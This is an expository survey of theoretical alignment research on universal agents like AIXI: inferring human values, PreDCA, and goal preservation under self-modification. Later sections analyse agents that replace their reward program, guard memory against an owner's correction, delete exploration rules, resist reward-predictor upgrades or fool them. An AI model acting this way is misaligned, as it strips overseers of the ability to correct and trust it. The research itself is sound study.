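A counterfactual learner has to predict what its user would have said, so it needs a model of the user. If that model is detailed enough, it may also represent what the user wants. Several authors have therefore proposed that a universal agent find the other agents in its model of the world and adopt their goals. Potapov and Rodionov point out that AIXI can already reconstruct the people around it, as it can any other computable pattern, but its decision rule has no way to use their values.

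### Rewards as a starting point

Potapov and Rodionov compare a new universal agent to an infant. A safe goal has to refer to things like other people's welfare, and a new agent has no concepts for these, so its teachers have to begin with rewards. To avoid wireheading, the agent should use these rewards to discover which features of the world they depended on, and then value those features for their own sake instead of continuing to maximise the rewards. It can then partly or wholly ignore new rewards.

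To do this, the agent needs states that it can recognise when they recur, which AIXI lacks. Potapov and Rodionov divide each hypothesis into a program $S$, which contains what many stretches of experience have in common, and a short description $q_i$ of each stretch. Running $S$ on $q_i$ reproduces the stretch, and the agent looks for the $S$ that minimises

$$\ell(S) + \sum_i \ell(q_i).$$

For a household robot, $S$ might contain the rules by which rooms produce camera pictures, while $q_i$ records that the robot is in the kitchen and the stove is on. These descriptions serve as states, and the agent attaches a value to each. It then looks for patterns among the descriptions and uses them to build a more abstract level. The lower level stays fixed, because changing $S$ would detach the values from their states. Teachers don't have to give rewards directly, because they can show disapproval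 by bringing about a state that the agent already considers worse, much as parents appeal to what a child already cares about.

Hibbard proposed that an agent first safely learn a model of the world, including the values of everyone in it, and only then act on those values. Potapov and Rodionov reply that the first stage would never end, because new people with unknown values keep being born. They also consider that stage unnecessary, since an infant agent cannot form a dangerous plan without the concepts to express it. Their argument is reassuring only if the agent's values develop at least as fast as its abilities, and they admit they have no proof that their method is safe.

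### Keeping a value after the reward stops

The first experiment uses a small artificial world. The agent leaves a starting state, passes through ten levels of five states each, and returns to the start. Each action gives a random "somatic" reward between 0 and 1, representing bodily pleasure. One state on the last level is dangerous, and the only action available there also gives a "social" reward of −100.

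After a training period, the experimenters replace all the somatic rewards with new random ones. One agent continues to receive the social penalty. For two others, the experimenters switch it off. The first of these is an ordinary learner that now receives only somatic rewards. The second has stored the values it learned during training, and adds a scaled version of them to each new reward. The paper reports these percentages of bad states:

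| World | Penalty still on | Penalty off, ordinary learner | Penalty off, stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have certain results | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Actions have random results | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random results, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The agent with stored values avoids the danger about as well as the one that still receives the penalty. But it is unclear what the percentages measure. A trip through the levels takes eleven actions, so if 30.2 per cent of trips ended in the dangerous state, this would lower the average reward by about 2.7 per action. The ordinary learner's average reward would then be below −1.7, but the paper reports 0.0. The average rewards do show the same large gap between the ordinary learner and the other two.

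This world is much simpler than AIXI's. It has 51 states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the dangerous state is the same after training as before, so a table of remembered values is enough. A universal agent would have to recognise the danger in circumstances it had never met. The program $S$ is meant to do this, but the experiment doesn't include it. The agent also can't tamper with its rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether the design prevents tampering, the problem that motivated the design.

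### An ethical bias

The second part of the proposal builds other agents into the form of every hypothesis:

$$\tilde q = \Big(q_{\text{env}},\; \big\{\tilde p^{(i)}, h^{(i)}\big\}_{i=1}^{N}\Big).$$

Here $q_{\text{env}}$ describes the world apart from its agents, $\tilde p^{(i)}$ is the program of the $i$th agent, and $h^{(i)}$ is a guess at what that agent has seen and done. This form, which Potapov and Rodionov call an "ethical bias", makes descriptions of worlds with people in them shorter and easier to learn. Unlike AIXI's programs, it also gives the designer a labelled place to look for a person's goals. But setting $N = 0$ gives an ordinary AIXI hypothesis, so programs that predict people without representing them as agents remain in the mixture.

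The second experiment tests whether an agent could detect another agent in its world. A learner shares a small world with an "adult" that pursues fixed rewards of its own. If the learner assumes that it is alone, the adult's actions appear random, and recording their effects takes extra bits at every step. A hypothesis that includes the adult must also describe the adult's learning rule and rewards, but it can then predict most of the adult's actions. For example, if this description takes 5,000 bits and saves half a bit per step, it makes up for its extra length after 10,000 steps. In both a deterministic and a random world, the two-agent description was longer than the one-agent description at first but became much shorter.

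Potapov and Rodionov did not have the learner search for this description. They also didn't compare it with descriptions that gave the adult the wrong values. The result therefore shows that a correct hypothesis about another agent can be shorter than some alternatives, but not that a learner would find it or identify the other agent's wishes.

The learner used a simpler method to infer the adult's wishes. It repeated one action in a given state for a while, counted how often the world returned to that state, and then tried another action. If the state came up more often after one of the actions, the learner inferred that the adult preferred that action. It added its estimates of the adult's preferences to its own reward. The adult then earned almost as much reward as when the learner received the adult's rewards directly, and more than when the learner ignored them. This method works because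 the adult is good at getting what it wants. If the adult kept returning to states it disliked, the learner would infer the wrong wishes.

Potapov and Rodionov leave open which "theory of mind" could describe different kinds of real agents, what should count as an agent, and how to combine the values of several agents. They also ask whether an empathic agent might find it efficient to model the universe as an agent, and then adopt the universe's values. Potapov wrote in a 2017 mailing-list discussion that other researchers had shown no interest in the framework and that he had lost interest in developing it. He still thought it more natural than trying to make an agent ethical before it knew anything about the world.

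### Concern for others without empathy

That discussion was about a proposal that tries to derive concern for others from rationality alone. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, treats a mind as a series of "mind-states", each a snapshot of a whole brain that includes its pleasure and suffering. A random program on a universal computer prints a sequence of such states. An agent knows its present state $a$ but not where in the sequence it is. Its expected total utility is a weighted sum over all mind-states $b$, and up to a constant factor the weights are

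$$w(b \mid a) \approx 2^{-K(b \mid a)},$$

where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $b$ from $a$. Nothing in the formula requires $b$ to belong to the same person. If it takes 100 bits to get from someone's present mind-state to their own state tomorrow and 110 to get to a stranger's, the stranger's pleasure counts for about a thousandth as much as their own.

Leuenberger calls this theory universal algorithmic ethics. It compares the average weight people should give to others with the average weight they should give to their own future states. Egoism is more rational if the ratio is close to zero, and utilitarianism is more rational if it is close to one. He doesn't estimate the ratio, which would require a new line of research. The answer could depend heavily on the choice of universal computer. The derivation also starts by counting the utility of every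 mind-state in the sequence as part of the agent's own total, a step an egoist would reject.

One objection is that an agent could reverse the sign of everyone else's utility and would then be rational to make others miserable. Leuenberger replies that a function that does this must single out one agent, which makes it more complex than a function that treats everyone alike. This reply doesn't cover a function that reverses the sign for everyone, including the agent itself, because that function singles out nobody.

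The theory also implies that the weight of artificial minds falls towards zero if their hardware makes their mind-states much harder to extract from a description of the physical world. Leuenberger concludes that people could then exploit them fully, but adds that they should have appropriate rights until someone has engineered such hardware and done the calculation.

Leuenberger denies that the theory is a tool for building safe AI, and refers readers who want one to Potapov and Rodionov. But he argues that it is morally better than compassion, because a compassionate agent that feels what others seem to feel would use a machine that made everyone miserable while making them look happy, and an agent that followed his theory would not. When Leuenberger posted the draft in 2017, Potapov answered that his own agent might refuse the machine too, because it values the states it believes to be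 real and would give no value to a known delusion. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) wrote that the earlier paper had been difficult to understand, and addressed only the narrower question of how much conscious experience equivalent minds have when they run on different hardware.

### One behaviour, opposite goals

An agent that adopts people's values has to infer them, and the most obvious evidence is what people do. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, argues that human values are too complex to formalise by hand and proposes a general framework for estimating a person's values from their behaviour. The framework draws on Solomonoff's induction, AIXI and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with random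 errors. But people also make systematic errors, and a method that ignores these will treat them as preferences.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a universal agent cannot infer a person's values by considering every combination of values and errors and favouring the simplest. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns a reward function into a policy. The observer must split the person's policy $\pi$ into a planner and a reward function that satisfy $p(R) = \pi$.

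Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely and can predict what the person would do in every situation, so the observer learns nothing by watching for longer. Every reward function still fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. The no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues therefore applies too, and anything the observer does on the person's behalf could lead to high regret.

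Opposite goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, Ruth chooses fruit over cake and walks instead of taking a taxi.

| Option | Does Ruth choose it? | Reward if she wants to be healthy | Reward if she wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Cake | No | −1 | 1 |
| Walk | Yes | 1 | −1 |
| Taxi | No | −1 | 1 |

If Ruth wants to be healthy and always picks the option with the highest reward, she takes the fruit and walks. If she wants the opposite and always picks the option with the lowest reward, she also takes the fruit and walks. In general, the anti-rational planner $-p$ does with $R$ whatever $p$ would do with $-R$, so the two minus signs cancel:

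$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A robot that shops for Ruth needs to know which reading is right. If it gives the healthy reading a weight of $w$ and the opposite reading $1-w$, fruit is worth $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$ and cake is worth $1 - 2w$. With equal weights, the robot is indifferent. Favoring the simpler reading barely helps, because a program that finds the smallest number in a list is about as long as one that finds the largest, and reversing all the signs in a table takes few symbols. If the opposite reading is one bit shorter on the robot's universal computer, then $w = 1/3$, cake is worth $1/3$, and the robot buys cake.

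### Why simplicity favours the wrong readings

Armstrong and Mindermann also identify three degenerate readings that fit any behaviour:

- Ruth wants nothing and simply follows $\pi$.
- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what $\pi$ says and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it.
- She gets −1 for doing what $\pi$ says and 0 for anything else, and she minimises her reward.

All three readings are nearly as simple as any reading can be. A short program can take the simplest pair that fits Ruth's behaviour, apply the pair's planner to its reward function to get $\pi$, and then build any of the three from $\pi$. The shortest description of each is therefore at most a few bits longer than that of the simplest pair.

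The intended reading has to contain more than $\pi$, because it must specify which of Ruth's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to state the size of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this information takes only 30 bits beyond what predicting Ruth requires, the intended reading has about a billionth of the weight of a degenerate one.

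The claim about degenerate readings has a proof, but the proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language in which the conversions are short. One could invent a language in which the intended pair has the shortest description of all. The claim that the intended reading is much longer is a conjecture, based on the fact that people disagree about what is rational, within and between cultures, and even change their own minds depending on the order of the questions. If the conjecture were false, the degenerate readings would lose their advantage, but Ruth's opposite goal would still be as simple as her real one.

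Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate readings remain, with some adjustments, when the measure includes a program's running time as well as its length. A rule that the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex would exclude the three standard cases but not the opposite goal, because reversing the signs of both barely changes their complexity.

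### What the observer has to assume

People infer one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and see the result as a version of David Hume's argument that what ought to be does not follow from what is. One such assumption might be that people usually choose what is better for them. This would rule out the interpretation that Ruth always chooses what she wants least, but would not identify her occasional mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think it reasonable to hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer what people want.

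Another reply is that a person consists of more than a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but he is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have estimated her chances from her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he will win. An observer who sees only the call cannot tell which, but one who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she used the cards or Bob's manner. A universal agent might have such access if its hypotheses simulate her brain. It would still face the problem of ontology identification, because it would have to know which process in her brain represents "chance of winning".

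*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that simple utility functions hide the rational structure of people's values, in which some values generate others. An observer can use this structure to infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Ruth values her health, for example, she probably values sleep. This counts against the reading that she wants exactly what she does, since a bare list of her actions has no such structure. It counts less against the reading that she wants the opposite, since the structure stays the same when every value is reversed. If Ruth wanted to be ill, she would want to sleep badly for the same reason. To rule out the reversed values, the observer must already know the sign of at least one value.

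### Finding people among the programs

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, has developed a rule for inferring goals and a theory of where an agent should look for people. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, sets out the theory, which addresses AIXI's inability to consider itself part of the world. Each hypothesis covers both the results of computations and the state of the physical world, and different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the physical world is running, so the agent can find its own program in the world and people's programs too. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to a theory of belief that uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. Kosoy explains it in an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

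Once the agent has found a program $G$, Kosoy's rule scores each utility function $U$ by its simplicity and by how hard it would be to match $G$'s success by chance. In simplified form,

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\big[V_U(\pi) \geq V_U(G)\big]},$$

where $V_U$ is expected utility according to $U$, and $\xi$ is a fixed distribution from which the rule draws random policies.

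Suppose Ruth makes ten choices between a healthy and an unhealthy option, and $\xi$ gives equal probability to all 1,024 possible policies. If she always takes the healthy option, only her policy does that well at the goal of health, while every policy does at least as well as hers at the opposite goal. If the two goals are equally simple, health gets 1,024 times the weight. The rule favors health because it includes the assumption that agents tend to be better than chance at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

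Mistakes remain a problem. If Ruth takes the healthy option only seven times out of ten, 176 of the 1,024 policies are at least as healthy as hers. But if her goal is to make exactly the choices she made, only her own policy does as well. This gives that degenerate goal a 176-fold advantage, so health has the greater weight only if its description is at least eight bits shorter. Kosoy expects the utility functions of imperfect agents to be somewhat ambiguous, but thinks a designer can probably settle the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious.

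### PreDCA and its present status

In 2022, Kosoy combined these parts in a proposal called PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. In each hypothesis, the AI looks for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing. It then sorts them into humans and others. If it finds a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, it discards the hypothesis, because the hypothesis probably describes a simulation that a hostile agent is running to influence the AI. Finally, it pursues a combination of the human precursors' utility functions.

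This answers two of Potapov and Rodionov's open questions, at least in outline. An agent is a program that scores well on some simple utility function, and its values count if it is a human precursor. The definition also removes a motive for the AI to manipulate people. If it altered their brains to make their wishes easier to satisfy, the altered people would not be its precursors, and it would still pursue what people wanted before the change. The third question, how to combine values, remains open. Kosoy suggests either putting the utility functions on a common scale or letting the hypotheses vote on what to do, weighted by their prior probabilities.

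Kosoy acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may have serious gaps. For example, if a hypothesis says that a programmer was certain to create the AI, then supposing that the programmer did something else produces a contradiction, and the test may fail to identify the programmer as a precursor. Kosoy also notes that there is no concrete plan for a classifier that recognises humans. Building one would require knowledge from outside computer science.

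A deeper objection is that the underlying theory requires an agent never to prefer that fewer computations run. People do have such preferences, since many would rather a mind in constant agony did not exist. About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to it and wrote that every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange. She had made little progress on the theory's open problems, but she had found no new ones and still considered the theory her best guess. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which builds on the theory, calls it "still somewhat tentative". PreDCA is therefore a research plan and not yet a complete specification of an agent's values.

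Even an agent that identified Ruth's values correctly might not leave her in charge. If she wants to be healthy but takes the healthy option seven times out of ten, a robot with the same goal could achieve ten out of ten by making her choices for her. Armstrong and Mindermann draw this conclusion about any robot that serves an irrational person's preferences as well as possible, and note that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. Kosoy has a similar worry about PreDCA, because an AI that became confident of its users' utility functions would defer to the users only as far as those functions required. The robot will respect any wish Ruth has to make her own decisions only if it has inferred that wish and given it enough weight.

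## Would the agent keep the values it was given?

A robot that has correctly inferred Ruth's values will serve them only as long as it keeps them. A capable robot could learn to rewrite the memory that stores them, replacing them with a goal that counts every outcome as perfect, which is much easier to meet than keeping someone healthy. Dewey replied that an agent uses its present utility function to judge a future in which its values have been rewritten. Later authors tried to prove that this is enough to stop the agent from rewriting them, and found that it depends on how the agent predicts its own behaviour.

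### From an argument to a proof

The self-rewriting program in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* changes its code only after it proves that the change is useful according to its current utility function. It will therefore replace that function only if the replacement is useful according to the current one.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, extended the claim to almost all advanced systems. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later self still pursues it, so the agent has a reason to protect its goal, whatever that goal is. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products,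 and a defeated military system might accept a goal that keeps part of its old one to avoid destruction.

Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that his agent cannot do strictly better by switching to another program. After each history, the agent chooses both an action and the program that will choose its later actions. If switching to another program were strictly better, there would have to be an observation after which that program went on to do strictly better. But the present program already picks the best available combination of action and successor after every observation, so there is no such observation.

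The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the second assumption by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no gain. But the assumption has a weakness, because an agent that doesn't understand what a change would do to it may see no difference between a harmless change and a disastrous one.

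### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed the rule about ties. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will use from then on. The agent can install any utility function at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do.

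Let $u_t$ be the function in force at cycle $t$ and $h_k$ the history up to cycle $k$, leaving out any record of the modifications. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that maximise three different quantities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{plan}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
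\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The subscript "plan" means that the agent expects to follow today's plan however it modifies itself. "Real" means that it predicts each later action from the function it will be using by then. The hedonistic agent scores each cycle by the function it has just installed, while the other two always use today's function. The realistic agent is essentially the one a reader suggested to Heinisch.

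Suppose a household robot has $\gamma = 0.9$, so the weights on all evenings add up to 10. Its present function assigns 0.8 to an evening of cleaning and 0.1 to an evening of neglect. Tonight, while it cleans, it can install a function that assigns 1 to everything. A robot with that function has no reason to clean, so suppose it stops.

| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of installing the easy one |
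|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 |

The hedonistic robot installs the easy function because it expects a score of 1 every evening, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, the highest value possible. The ignorant robot expects to go on cleaning either way, so it is indifferent. The realistic robot expects 0.8 tonight and 0.1 every evening afterwards, for a discounted total of $0.8 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.7$, so it refuses.

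The ignorant robot's indifference offers little protection. If the installation also saved enough battery to add 0.01 to tonight's utility, the robot would go ahead with it and end up with 1.71 by its original standard. It might just as easily damage its own circuits. Under Hibbard's rule about ties, an ignorant agent with nothing to gain keeps its program, so Everitt and colleagues object that his result also holds for ignorant agents. Hibbard showed that one optimal policy never modifies itself, while they wanted to know whether every optimal policy is safe.

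A realistic agent that acts optimally will provably keep acting optimally by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse, by that function, after some percept. Every percept has a positive probability in the model, so choosing this successor lowers the expected value of the present action, and an optimal agent chooses a better one. The same argument applies to each later successor. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, as long as its later choices remain optimal by the original function. A successor might also be programmed to act badly in situations that its own choices will never lead to, but this does no harm.

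Everitt and colleagues call part of this result nearly tautological, because they measure an agent's performance by its original utility function, which is also what a realistic agent maximises. The proof also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each action will do to its own code. An agent that has to discover this could damage itself first.

A realistic agent can also give up its goal deliberately, as in Omohundro's exceptions. Suppose the owner will scrap the robot tomorrow unless it accepts a new function that would lead it to keep the house in a state worth 0.5 an evening. Refusing is worth 1.7, because the house would be neglected, while accepting is worth $0.8 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.3$, so the robot accepts.

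### Protecting the goal but not the reward function

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess agent that submits its moves as text. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command to set its utility to 1 for everything. A hedonistic agent submits the command and afterwards only needs to stop anyone from reversing it. A realistic agent doesn't submit the command, because its later self would play worse chess, but it might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

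Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report explains why. Everitt and Hutter distinguish agents that are aware that their policy may change from agents that are not:

$$V^{\text{aware}} = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\tilde u \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_t = \pi)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\text{unaware}} = \mathbb{E}_\xi[\tilde u \mid \mathrm{do}(\pi_{t:\infty} = \pi)].$$

On the left, the agent supposes that it adopts the policy $\pi$ now and predicts what will happen to that policy later. On the right, it supposes that it will follow $\pi$ forever. The left side corresponds to the realistic agent and the right side to the ignorant agent, but the aware agent also considers changes that it doesn't make itself.

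Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each night that a hacker installs a function under which the robot neglects the house. Let $V$ be the value of carrying on without protection. A neglected house is worth 1 in total from then on, so

$$V = 0.8 + 0.9\,(0.95\,V + 0.05 \cdot 1),$$

which gives $V \approx 5.8$. If guarding its memory costs the robot 0.1 an evening and removes the risk, guarding is worth 7. The aware robot therefore guards its memory. The unaware robot compares 7 with 8 and doesn't bother.

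Everitt and Hutter call the lack of any desire to stay aligned "meta-misalignment". They consider it worse than most accidents because a robot with a corrupted goal works towards something else, while a robot with a broken arm usually leaves the world much as it would have been without it.

An aware version of AIXI has no reason to protect the reward function that its designers wrote. Its utility function is the sum of the rewards it receives, whatever program produces them. If it replaces the designers' program with one that always returns 1, its later self will still maximise received reward, so its utility function is intact. In the example, it expects a reward of 10 from the replacement and 8 from honest work. It would, however, resist an edit that made it stop valuing reward.

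The result changes if the agent scores simulated futures with today's reward program. That program is then part of its utility function, and replacing it is worth only 1.7 to an aware agent. An unaware agent of this type has no motive to corrupt or defend the program. Designers who want the agent to protect their reward function therefore need it to be aware and to score futures with today's program.

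### The price of a stable goal

The same calculation applies if the owner, rather than a hacker, might change the robot's function. If the function is mistaken and there is a 5 per cent chance each night that the owner will correct it, the robot stands to lose just as much, judged by its current function, and has the same reason to guard its memory. Everitt and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of realistic agents. A realistic agent with a fixed goal is not corrigible, the term researchers use for an agent that accepts correction.

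Learning causes a similar conflict. Suppose designers overwrite the robot's utility function every Sunday with their latest estimate of what Ruth wants. The robot will generally score higher on this week's function if it keeps pursuing this week's goal, so a realistic robot has a reason to stop the updates. It may stop exploring for the same reason. Suppose designers make it act at random on 5 per cent of evenings so that it learns more about the house. If a random evening is worth 0.3 instead of 0.8, the rule lowers the average value of an evening by 0.025. The robot will delete the rule unless it expects to gain more than that from what it learns.

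A value learner of Dewey's kind avoids the Sunday problem because its learning is part of a fixed utility function, so new evidence doesn't replace its goal. But the agent then also preserves its rule for interpreting evidence, along with any mistakes in that rule. Everitt and Hutter consider agents with a separate component, called a reward predictor, that learns from people what to reward. An aware agent would usually resist an upgrade to this component, since the upgrade changes its utility function. If the agent meanwhile improves its own reasoning, it may become much better at fooling the predictor than the predictor is at judging it.

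Designers could instead make the agent unaware that changes to itself would affect its later choices. It would then accept corrections, like the unaware agent in the rocks and diamonds example. However, it would not defend itself against hackers or try to improve itself, since it wouldn't see that better hardware would help its future policy. Everitt and Hutter also find that it isn't fully corrigible. If the robot has built a second robot to help with the cleaning, correcting the first leaves the second with the old goal.

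Unawareness is also hard to restore once lost, because an aware agent resists being made unaware. An unaware agent doesn't resist being made aware. Everitt and Hutter expect both types to have uses and leave open how to build practical agents that are reliably one or the other. They suggest that whether a simple learning program is aware may depend on its algorithm. A program that estimates the value of an action by assuming that it will act optimally afterwards is usually unaware, while one that learns from the actions it actually takes afterwards seems to be aware in at least some settings.

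### When the world can rewrite the agent

In the 2016 model, only the agent changes its utility function, and its percepts never depend on which function it has installed. Hibbard's proof likewise assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. These assumptions may not hold for a physical robot, because the owner who scraps robots with the wrong goal can read its program and the hacker can change it.

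Ring and Orseau (2011) called an agent mortal if its environment can read and write its code. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) warn that an agent that doesn't recognise this possibility may tend towards highly risky behaviour. They begin with a "space-embedded" agent, whose code and memory are part of the environment but which still runs on a separate, unlimited computer. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, but the environment decides what that program will be, so it may change the agent even if the agent proposes to stay the same.

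This rules out any guarantee that an agent will do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For every reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that reads its code and gives it 0 forever, while giving 1 to every other agent. Keeping a goal is also different from keeping a program. If an environment punishes one exact program, an agent running it could gain by changing an irrelevant line and still pursue the same goal. If the environment punishes the goal itself, the agent has to weigh keeping the goal against the punishment, as the robot did when its owner threatened to scrap it.

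A related problem arises if the environment can alter the agent's memory. The agent then can't rely on its record of the past, which a utility function over histories scores. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), also by Orseau and Ring, shows that in some such environments only truly random behaviour is optimal.

### An agent that the world computes

Orseau and Ring's final model removes the separate computer as well. The environment runs the agent, so the agent gets only as much computing time as the environment provides. The designers choose a first program $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits, the most they are prepared to write, and after that the environment determines everything. The best first program is the one with the highest value $V(\pi_1)$, where

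$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content of the agent's memory at step $t$, $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of earlier contents, and $\rho$ is a belief about how the environment will change the memory. The formula has no separate actions or observations because both are now changes to shared memory.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells containing a particular pattern, its "heart". Utility is 1 as long as the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial program is the one that avoids them longest. The heart may drift out of the original square, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may soon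 disappear.

In this model, the agent need not store its utility function anywhere, and its cells might avoid every threat without representing the goal. Designers use the function $u$ to choose the first program, and nothing that happens on the grid can change it. An agent "keeps its values" if its later states still score well under $u$. By definition, the best first program does this as well as any program of its length can. But this leaves the whole problem to the designers, who have to find that program before the agent starts. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the first program, such as programmers, make genuine choices.

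In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world. But they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

### Can AIXI learn about itself?

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect events in the game to alter their mind. AIXI plans as if nothing in the environment could overwrite its policy, which makes it unaware in the sense used above.

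Connecting AIXI to its own source code would not fix this. A reader of the forum post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* considers doing so with AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and computing time. At first, it would still wrongly assume that its outputs can't change its code. The reader expects it to soon replace itself with a useless successor, because it would have no good model of what its changes do. The reader adds that any agent without detailed initial knowledge of its surroundings has this problem.

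An agent could instead try to learn how it works. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* proposes agents that learn to model how they calculate future value, as part of a method to stop them from corrupting their source of reward. Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct change to AIXI. The standard mixture $\xi$ predicts percepts and takes actions as given, whereas their "joint AIXI" uses one universal distribution over the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting both what the agent does and what it sees.

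They test this on perhaps the simplest environment possible, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 each cycle and receives that number as its reward. If the copying rule takes ten bits to describe, AIXI's ordinary mixture gives the correct rewards a probability of at least about a thousandth, however long the sequence gets. Its predictions must therefore become nearly perfect. Under the joint distribution, the probability of the correct rewards falls to zero for some sequences of actions. On those sequences, the agent keeps failing to predict with confidence that its reward will match its action, a pattern a person would see at once.

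Rescaling the predictions at each step to add up to 1 repairs this failure. The lost probability is therefore semimeasure loss, meaning it is assigned to no outcome at all rather than to the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the rescaled version learns every deterministic computable environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. They think this probably doesn't extend to environments involving chance, but leave the question open.

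The failure is a worst case caused by incomputable sequences of actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them correctly describes how it chooses actions. They write that it is hard to guarantee anything useful about predicting the actions themselves.

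This matters for goal preservation because a realistic agent refuses the easy goal only if it can predict what it would do after accepting it. Everitt and colleagues give their agent this knowledge, while joint AIXI would have to learn it. Self-AIXI forms beliefs about its own policy but treats that policy and the environment as independent. If damp in the kitchen made its choices erratic, Self-AIXI would not treat the erratic choices by themselves as evidence that the kitchen was damp.

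Wyeth and Hutter have more hope for reflective AIXI, which researchers at MIRI developed. Its hypotheses include programs that can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. The agent is then no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can have a correct hypothesis about itself. One such oracle is limit computable, which suggests a way to approximate the agent. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable.

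## Does the choice of prior change what a goal leads to?

Two agents with the same utility function can act in opposite ways if their beliefs differ. Suppose two robots want Ruth to be healthy. One believes the tablets in her cupboard are vitamins, so it hands them to her. The other believes they are poison, so it throws them away. Evidence would normally settle such a disagreement, but some initial beliefs stop a universal agent from ever gathering the evidence against them. A universal agent's initial beliefs depend on which universal computer its designer uses to measure simplicity.

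The decision rule multiplies weights by utilities, so if the utility function scores programs, as Mennen's does, doubling a program's weight has the same effect on the agent's behavior as doubling that program's utility. Since the choice of computer determines the weights, it is partly a choice of goal.

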